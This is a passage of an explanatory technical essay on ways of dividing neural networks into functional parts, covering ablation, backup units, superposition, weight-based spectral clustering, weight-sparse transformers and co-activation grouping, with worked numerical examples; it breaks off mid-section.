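# Disjoint and overlapping ways of dividing a neural network into functional parts

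## What it means to divide a network into parts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, but nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Interpretability is the effort to find those steps. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compare this work to reverse engineering an engine, which involves breaking it into simpler components, proposing what each one does, and then testing the proposals.

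How a researcher divides a network limits what anyone can conclude from the division. Some methods put every neuron in exactly one group. Others let groups share neurons, and still others produce no groups, only scores for how much each piece mattered on a given input. The choice matters for safety because a developer might want to claim that a dangerous capability sits in one identifiable part of a model and that removing this part removes the capability.

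### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons form a list of *d* numbers, which is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two units of neuron 1's activation for every unit of neuron 2's.

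Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and then a block of ordinary neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

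h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus a sum of contributions. This makes transformers convenient to divide into parts, since a researcher can delete one contribution and still run the rest of the computation.

Here, a *unit* is whatever a method sorts into parts, and a *part* is a set of units to which the method assigns one function. Units can be neurons, attention heads or layers, which the architecture supplies. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally along these lines, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Units can also be directions in activation space. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses rank-1 pieces of weight matrices, each the product of one column and one row of numbers.

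### Switching units off

*Ablation* means switching a unit off to see what changes. Researchers replace the unit's activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on some other input, and these choices are not equivalent. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place them on one scale, using pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. At +1 the unit keeps its normal activation, at −1 it takes its activation from the other prompt, and at 0 its activation is halfway between the two and no longer distinguishes the prompts. Where zero and average ablation fall on the scale depends on the data. A statement such as "ablation removed 80% of the behaviour" is therefore incomplete without the replacement value and the prompts.

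A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when the other units under test are turned off. A part that performs one of several required steps is necessary but not sufficient, while either of two redundant copies is sufficient but not necessary.

Both terms are relative to the test. Redundant pathways can make a feature that the model uses look dispensable (*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, 2026), and a feature that is necessary on one set of inputs may have a substitute on another (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that if ablating a set of components changes a model's behaviour on the tested prompts, this shows the effect of that ablation on those prompts but does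 not establish a unique location for the behaviour. *Exclusive location* is the much stronger claim that the capability depends on one part and that the network cannot produce or readily regain it without that part.

### One set of measurements, three tables

In an invented example, a network has four neurons and two functions, A and B. A researcher ablates neurons and records how much of each function the network loses, averaged over the test inputs.

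| Neurons ablated | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 80% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 and 4 together | 5% | 100% |

The single-neuron losses in a column can add up to more than 100%, because several neurons may each be necessary for the same function. Neuron 4 appears to contribute nothing when the researcher ablates it alone, but when neuron 3 is off, neuron 4 produces the 20% of B that remains.

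A *hard partition* puts every unit in exactly one part, so each row of its table contains a single 1.

| Neuron | Part A | Part B | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 2 must be assigned to one part, and it goes in A because 60 is more than 50. Neuron 4 goes in the remainder because ablating it alone gave no reason to put it elsewhere. The column for part B contains only neuron 3.

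An *overlapping assignment* allows more than one 1 in a row, so a neuron can belong to several parts. For example, a rule might assign a neuron to every part that loses at least 10% of its function when the neuron is ablated.

| Neuron | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 now appears in both columns. If the cut-off were 5% instead of 10%, neuron 3 would belong to A as well. The table also shows the same 1 for a neuron responsible for half of B and a neuron responsible for four fifths of it.

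*Soft attribution* drops membership and keeps a graded score, which may change with the input. If the test set held only two inputs, the averages in the first table could have come from these scores:

| Neuron | A, input 1 | A, input 2 | B, input 1 | B, input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

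Neuron 2 hardly matters to B on input 1 but matters more than neuron 3 on input 2. Neither table of 1s and 0s shows this. Scores of this kind can also be found without ablating neurons one by one. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives each piece of a weight matrix a causal importance for each input and each position in the text, which sets how far the method may turn the piece down for that input and position. Soft attribution doesn't list a part's members, so someone who wants to say which neurons make up part B must still choose a cut-off.

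### Why "B lives only in neuron 3" is false

The measurements contradict the claim that the hard partition suggests. Ablating neuron 2 removes half of B, so B depends on a neuron that the partition assigns to A. With neuron 3 off, a fifth of B continues through neuron 4. The overlapping table and the soft scores correct the mistake about neuron 2 but not the one about neuron 4, because every entry in them comes from ablating one neuron in an otherwise intact network, so none of them measures what neuron 4 contributes when neuron 3 is off.

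Real networks also have components like neuron 4. GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The *circuit* for this task, the units and connections that researchers credit with the behaviour, includes three attention heads that write the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

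Gong and colleagues also prove that no score computed for single units in the intact model can always distinguish dormant backups from useless units. They construct a case in which one of each has the same activation, the same influence on the output as measured by the usual derivative, and the same ablation effect of zero. They propose measuring each unit's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and looking for an increase. In the invented network, neuron 4's effect on B would rise from 0 to 20 percentage points. In GPT-2 small, ranking units by this increase identified the eight documented backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. However, the researcher must already know which heads to remove.

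Some researchers dispute that such units "take over" at all. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the units always act on the output with a fixed strength, usually against the main component, and that ablation merely removes what they were opposing. Of the ten heads that their intervention could reach in the GPT-2 name circuit, seven fit this account, and all seven acted against the main component. If this account is right, "dormant" is misleading for those heads, but single ablations would still understate the main component's importance.

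Neuropsychology has a test that looks stronger, the *double dissociation*, in which ablating one part harms function A and spares B, while ablating another part harms B and spares A. The standard clinical example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses, is that damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Clinicians infer that the two areas are relatively independent. Neurons 1 and 3 show this pattern except for the 5% loss of A, even though neuron 2 serves both functions and neuron 4 backs up one of them. Beyond toy examples, *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which distributed networks produce double dissociations without having separable components.

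A computer chip shows even more plainly that removing a part can mislead us about its function, because the chip's engineers know what every part does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip in which the experimenters removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game, and removing some of the rest stopped only one game. These last transistors implement simple general operations such as addition, so it would be wrong to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. Researchers have since applied lesion methods to language models. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), ablations produced deficits resembling particular kinds of aphasia, the loss of language after brain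 damage, but the deficits were highly entangled.

### The unit and the membership rule are separate choices

It is easy to assume that neurons go with hard partitions and directions with overlapping ones. The two choices are independent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French". Take two neurons and two features with strengths f₁ and f₂, and store the features along the two diagonals of the plane instead of along the neuron axes:

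neuron 1 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2, neuron 2 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Suppose two neurons both respond to two features, and each feature lies along one diagonal of the plane formed by the neurons' activations. If the units are neurons, the parts overlap because each neuron belongs to both, but if the units are the diagonal directions, each belongs to exactly one part and the division is a hard partition. Saying that the parts do not overlap therefore means little without naming the units. Switching off one diagonal to remove a feature will change the activations of both neurons.

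### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Both neurons in that example are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires that the neuron be strongly active for two distinct concepts and that intervening on it change behaviour tied to each. Looser evidence is common. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 the 30% of neurons most active for one class of film review overlap by more than 60% with those most active for the other class. Random choice would give an overlap of about 30%. However, a neuron can be highly active on all film reviews without doing anything for either class, so the overlap is better evidence of shared activity than of shared function.

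*Superposition* is one proposed explanation. A network in superposition stores more features than its activation space has dimensions by representing them as directions that are not quite perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to squeeze a long list of features through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. When many features were present at once, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, they stored extra features in overlapping directions and tolerated some interference.

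The smallest case shows why rarity helps. Shi and colleagues store two on-or-off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, which is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*². A ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when *p* is 0.01, while the best linear readout explains at most half.

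If features outnumber neurons, some neuron must serve several of them, so superposition implies polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes. Both neurons in the example above are polysemantic, yet nothing is in superposition, because the two features lie along perpendicular diagonals in a two-dimensional space. Shi and colleagues also describe models with more neurons than they needed, in which two features started out on the same neuron by chance and training left them there. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely share a word form, as the two meanings of "bank" do. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

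The explanation affects how much a better choice of units can help. If the features lie along perpendicular directions that are not aligned with the neuron axes, a rotation can give each feature its own axis, and a hard partition of those axes is possible. No rotation can do this under superposition, because a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. Methods for superposition learn a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions, and the resulting parts have to share neurons.

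## Grouping neurons by the connections between them

The simplest way to make a hard partition is to group neurons using only the weights between them, putting strongly connected neurons in the same part. This doesn't require running the network on any data. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) developed a version of this method that later researchers extended.

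### From weights to groups

The method first turns the network into a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Every neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge if a weight connects them. The edge's strength is the absolute value of that weight, so −3 counts the same as 3. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the nodes are the filters' output channels.

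A neuron's *degree* is the total strength of its edges. For a group of neurons X, the volume vol(X) is the sum of its members' degrees, and W(X, X̄) is the total strength of the edges that run from X to neurons outside it. The normalised cut, or *n-cut*, of a division into k groups is

n-cut = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, X̄ₖ)/vol(Xₖ).

Each term is the fraction of one group's connection strength that goes to neurons outside the group. A low n-cut means that the groups are nearly separate. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average of these fractions.

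No known algorithm finds the lowest possible n-cut quickly on every large graph. Filan and colleagues therefore use normalised spectral clustering, which solves an easier approximation:

1. Write the edge strengths as a matrix A and the degrees as a diagonal matrix D, and compute D⁻¹(D − A), the normalised Laplacian.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector holds one number per neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
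3. Use a neuron's k numbers as its coordinates.
4. Run k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k groups around k centres.

If the graph consisted of k disconnected pieces, all the neurons in a piece would get the same coordinates and the algorithm would recover the pieces exactly. Real networks are far from this case, but the algorithm still assigns each neuron to exactly one group. The main experiments use k = 12.

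### An n-cut by hand

Take a network with two inputs (a₁ and b₁), two hidden neurons (a₂ and b₂) and two outputs (a₃ and b₃).

| Edge | Strength |
|---|---|
| a₁–a₂ | 4 |
| a₂–a₃ | 4 |
| b₁–b₂ | 4 |
| b₂–b₃ | 4 |
| a₁–b₂ | 1 |
| a₂–b₃ | 1 |

The degrees of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 5, 9 and 4, so the group of a's has volume 18. The b's have degrees 4, 9 and 5, which also add up to 18. Two edges, each of strength 1, connect the two groups, so the n-cut is 2/18 + 2/18, or about 0.22.

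Other divisions have higher n-cuts. Putting a₁, b₁ and a₂ in one group cuts edges with a total strength of 10, giving an n-cut of 1.11. Splitting off a₃ alone gives 4/4 + 4/32, or about 1.13. A group of one neuron always adds 1 to the n-cut because all of its edges leave the group, which makes the algorithm less likely to split off single neurons.

### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

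An n-cut means little by itself, because uneven weights can lower it. If a layer has a few large weights and many near zero, some division will have a low n-cut regardless of where the large weights are.

Filan and colleagues control for this by shuffling the weights within each layer and clustering the shuffled network, repeating this 50 times. Shuffling keeps each layer's weights, and so their sparsity and unevenness, but removes the arrangement that training produced. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled versions, that arrangement is probably the reason.

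In the six-neuron network, each layer has the weights 4, 4, 1 and 0. One shuffle of the first layer connects a₁ to both a₂ and b₂ with strength 4, and b₁ to b₂ with strength 1. Even with the second layer unchanged, the n-cut of the best division into two groups rises from 0.22 to 0.57.

The control changes the conclusion about some real networks. L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of weights, improved the average n-cut of networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from 10.02 to 9.06. But shuffled versions of the L1 networks averaged 6.50, so training had left their connections less separable than a random arrangement of the same weights.

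### Which networks have separable connections

The clearest positive results come from small fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Filan and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and measured each one before and after pruning, which here meant gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero during further training. Without regularisation, all five networks beat all 50 of their shuffles on both datasets, before and after pruning. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, gave the same result with a wider gap. With L1 regularisation, no network beat its shuffles.

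The gaps are reliable but not large. The pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 8.35, against 9.25 for their shuffles. Dividing these figures by the number of groups, 12, gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, which was about 70% in the trained networks and 77% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, described such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

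Convolutional networks gave mixed results. After pruning, none of the small networks trained on the two datasets did better than its shuffles. VGG, a deeper convolutional design, was trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and gave reliable results only with both dropout and pruning. Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, all did better than at least 98 of 100 shuffles. The margin could again be tiny, as with ResNet-50, which had an n-cut of 4.125 while its shuffles averaged 4.185.

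Filan and colleagues also investigated where separable connections come from. Their "halves" datasets place two small images side by side. In one version, both images belong to the same class, and the network must name it. In the other, the classes are independent, and the network must add their numbers and give the last digit of the sum. The second task should favor networks that process the halves separately before combining them. Networks trained on it beat their shuffles more consistently. Before pruning, all five did so on the MNIST version, compared with two out of five for the same-class task. But on Fashion-MNIST their n-cuts were slightly higher than those of the same-class networks, so the advantage appeared only relative to shuffles.

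Training on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines gave n-cuts between those from training on either alone. This contradicted another prediction, that the mixture would give a lower n-cut than either alone if separate groups handled separate kinds of input.

Experiments with random images and random labels suggest that a network can be separable without learning meaningful sub-tasks. Networks that failed to learn the labels were no more separable than their shuffled copies. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more separable than their shuffled copies, by about as much as networks trained on real images were. Memorising noise doesn't obviously divide into separate functions, so a low n-cut is weak evidence that the groups correspond to functions.

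### Whether the groups have distinct functions

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested the groups' functions directly. They used the same method to cluster the neurons of image classifiers into 16 or 32 groups, then split each group by layer. They compared each set of neurons with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

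In one test, called a lesion, they disconnected the set and measured the loss of accuracy, both overall and for each class of image. Disconnecting a set specialised for cats, for example, should reduce accuracy much more on cats than on trucks. The other test was feature visualisation, which adjusts an input image to activate the whole set as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the neurons in a set, those neurons may respond to related things.

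The effect measure is 2x/(x + μ), where x is the result for the real set and μ is the average for the random sets. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.2 means that x is 1.5 times μ. The averages for groups found from the weights of the whole network were as follows.

| Network and dataset | Overall damage | Difference in damage between classes | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
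| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not reported | not reported | 1.06 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not reported |

In three of the five networks with lesion results, removing a typical group did less damage than removing random neurons. Hod and colleagues still count the lesion results as positive because they also tested whether unusually many groups ranked near the top of their comparison sets, and generally they did. The two findings are consistent if clustering picks out a few very important groups along with many unimportant ones. Clustering would then be useful for deciding where to look first, but these results don't show that the partition as a whole matches the network's functions.

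The class results are less encouraging, because in every network removing a real group spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing random neurons did. The visualisation scores were close to 1 for groups based on weights and up to 1.38 for groups based on correlated activity. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not identify what a group does.

### Training networks to be more separable

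Developers can change the training to make the groups more separate. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. A low kth smallest eigenvalue guarantees that a good division into k groups exists, and the eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so gradient-based training can reduce them. In small networks without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffled versions averaged 8.14, and only one network in ten had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions. With pruning as well, seven in ten did, compared with four in ten without the penalty, and test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

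An alternative that needed less computation was to weaken the connections between randomly chosen groups before training. This worked well in fully connected networks, without reducing accuracy, but much less well in convolutional ones.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises each weight in proportion to the length of its connection. The procedure also periodically swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the connections. On toy problems, the resulting groups are visible in a drawing of the network. For instance, when two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two independent pieces.

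A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three modules that were visible in a drawing of the network. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the modules vote on the answer, so they work together on a single function although their wiring is separate.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a more direct measure, the fraction of a layer's squared weight that stays inside groups. They first applied modified spectral clustering to a network trained normally on CIFAR-10. With two groups the fraction was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division, and they called the clusters "highly enmeshed". This agrees with the earlier n-cut results, which showed that trained networks can be reliably more clusterable than their shuffled versions and still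 be far from separable.

They then arbitrarily assigned neurons to groups of equal size and added a reward for keeping weight inside the groups. The reward doesn't specify which group performs which function, unlike methods that assign chosen capabilities to chosen modules. After training on CIFAR-10, some groups were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class, including one for trucks and another for deer. The circuits for individual classes were also smaller than those in the normally trained network, which had 61% more parameters on average.

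Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with four groups and report that most predictions needed only one or two of them. But according to the appendix, they counted the groups that *fail* to give the right answer when left on alone, so a count of one means that each of the other three groups succeeded by itself. On that reading, the training produced redundancy in many cases, and removing one group would not remove the ability.

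### Weight-sparse transformers

A more drastic approach is to remove most of the connections. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

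The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and looked for a circuit for each task rather than sorting all the neurons into groups. A task's circuit is the smallest set of nodes they could find that kept the loss below a target when every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss on code. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely harmed performance, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

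The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. In a different circuit, the model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The prediction held on new inputs, both in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability, which is better evidence for their explanation than a small circuit alone.

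Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found similarly small circuits in most comparisons but showed that the search can also produce circuits that don't reflect how the original model works. Drori used the search to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also played a different role after pruning. One separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

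In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun to match the first of two names. Drori pruned using only pairs of opposite gender, for which a circuit can succeed by looking at the second name. When the names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, and notes that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Even so, a circuit that passes a sufficiency test may use a mechanism that the intact model does not.

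The amount of computation required is a separate obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They have begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's answer shifted, but these results are preliminary.

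### What grouping by weights assumes

**Strong weights mark shared function.** *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested this with two subnetworks that each received one digit and needed to exchange only one bit, whether their digit was odd or even. On two of the three measures used, the subnetworks began to specialise in their own digits only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them were present. In a later version with smaller subnetworks, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) again found only weak specialisation at levels of separation that researchers would normally call very modular.

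A large weight may also do nothing useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) calculated the direct effect of each input token on each possible next token in a one-layer transformer. The largest effect of "IN" was to promote "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. These effects are products of several weight matrices, so they are only indirect evidence about individual neuron weights.

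Another difficulty is that rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change the n-cut without changing the network's output. In the six-neuron example, multiplying a₂'s incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds to its sum) by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, lowers the n-cut from 0.22 to 0.08. Filan and colleagues standardised the scale of the weights when they trained with the eigenvalue penalty, so that training could not lower the penalty just by rescaling.

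Grouping neurons by their connections assumes that neurons are the right units. If neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each serves several unrelated functions, a partition of neurons will combine unrelated functions however good the clustering is. The case against neurons is not settled, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that descriptions of language-model computations in terms of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. But a behaviour can depend on few neurons even if each of them also serves other behaviours, so this result does not rule out polysemantic neurons.

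Spectral clustering assigns each neuron to one group, however evenly its connections are divided among groups. Weight-sparse training does not impose this restriction, and Gao and colleagues found that it still left concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways.

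*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) notes that neither the number nor the sizes of the groups are known in advance. Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 groups, which shows that the general finding is stable but not that any one of those divisions is correct. With two groups, none of 40 networks was significantly more separable than shuffled versions of itself. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) avoids fixing the number in advance. It searches for the assignment of units to groups with the highest modularity score, which compares the connections inside groups with those expected by chance, and then counts the groups that result.

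## Grouping neurons by when they act together

A graph built from weights joins only neurons in adjacent layers, so two neurons in the same layer or twenty layers apart have no edge between them, even if they are often active together. Researchers can instead run the network on many inputs and link neurons that co-activate, meaning that they are active on the same inputs. The resulting groups depend on the inputs as well as the network.

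### Similar inputs and similar effects

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of grouping neurons in the MLP layers of T5, an early family of transformers. Activity in these layers is sparse, and in the 700-million-parameter version, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. One method grouped neurons with similar incoming weights, and the other grouped them using a co-activation graph. In this graph, the edge weight between two neurons is the product of their activations, summed over every training input on which both are active. Groups from the co-activation graph worked better. With a small extra network to pick the groups needed for each input, the model could use 10% to 30% of its MLP parameters and keep over 95% of its performance.

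However, Zhang and colleagues gave every group 32 neurons because groups of equal size are easier to run in parallel, so the boundaries between groups are partly an engineering choice. The result also shows only that each input needs few groups, so a group could still do different work on different inputs.

Co-activation reflects which inputs neurons respond to, but not how they affect the output. For example, two neurons in a digit classifier might respond to the same images, but one raises the score for "7" while the other lowers the score for "1". Conversely, two neurons might respond to different strokes but both raise the score for "7".

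Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested how much this matters in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They compared neurons using two measures based on inputs (whether the neurons' activities vary together, and whether they are sensitive to the same small changes in the pixels) and two based on effects (whether they influence the same outputs, and whether changing one alters the other's influence on the loss). They used each measure with and without normalisation, making eight in total, and for each of the eight they divided every layer into the clusters with the highest modularity score.

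Measures of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but clusters based on inputs had little in common with clusters based on effects. Training made the two kinds of clusters only slightly more alike. Much of the agreement among the effect measures was also present in 500 untrained networks, so it can't be evidence of learned functions. The agreement among the input measures appeared only with training.

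Dropout raised modularity more than any other regularisation Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of clusters barely changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the network would still work when dropout switched some of them off. This redundancy may explain why Filan and colleagues found more separable weights in networks trained with dropout. A high modularity score can therefore reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

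### Sorting neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, find neurons that act together by sorting neurons and texts into groups at the same time. This avoids presupposing that the network has a category for programming, for example, as a researcher would by collecting programming texts and seeing which neurons are active. They applied the method to three Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

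The data form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. An entry is the size of the neuron's activation, averaged over the text's tokens and then standardised, so that each neuron has an average of zero over all the texts. The method divides the neurons into K sets U₁, …, U_K and the texts into K sets S₁, …, S_K. Module k consists of U_k and S_k. The objective is a product,

L = ξ × B,

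where ξ is the average of all the entries whose neuron and text are in the same module. The balance score B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes,

B = K / (1/(|U₁||S₁|) + … + 1/(|U_K||S_K|)).

Without B, the best score could come from one very large module and many tiny ones. With four neurons, four texts and K = 2, two modules of two neurons and two texts each give B = 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4. One module of three neurons and three texts and another of one neuron and one text give B = 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8. The uneven division scores higher only if its average activation is more than 2.2 times that of the even division.

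Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the algorithm improves one division step by step:

1. Start from a rough division, for example one found by k-means.
2. Hold the text sets fixed. Take each neuron in turn and move it to the module that gives the highest L.
3. Hold the neuron sets fixed and do the same for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

The result is a division that no single move can improve, which need not be the best one overall.

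With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the algorithm reached an L of 25.2 million, compared with 16.9 million for the best of five standard clustering methods, as expected, since those methods are not designed to maximise L. A more independent test used each module's average activation to predict which of seven categories a new text belonged to, such as coding, translation or ethics. With 15 modules, the accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 79.1% for the best alternative. Yu and colleagues also had a language model name the modules from the texts that activated them most. With ten modules, one was for algorithmic programming. With 20, several narrower modules replaced it, including one for debugging.

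None of this can show that the modules are separate, because Yu and colleagues require every neuron and every text to belong to exactly one module, "to simplify the problem". They suggest looking afterwards for other modules in which a neuron takes part. A neuron that is almost equally active on mathematics and on code must go to one module, and L then excludes its activity on the other module's texts. The choice of data also favours separation, because the researchers kept only texts that fitted exactly one of the seven categories. This may have excluded requests to solve a mathematical problem by writing a program, where shared neurons would be easiest to see.

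Yu and colleagues show the separation most clearly in a heatmap, where each module's neurons are strongly active on that module's texts and weakly active on the others. Standardisation produces part of this contrast, because a neuron that averages zero over all texts and above zero on its own module's texts must average below zero on the rest. Yu and colleagues report no ablations, so the modules are groups of neurons with similar activity, and their effects on the output are untested.

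### Linking neurons that influence the same predictions

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons by both their activity and their effect, then tested the groups by ablation. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model, on ten million passages of educational web text, Wikipedia and mathematics.

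For each passage, or prompt, they take the token that the model considers most likely to come next, written ŷ, and score every MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt:

score = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h |.

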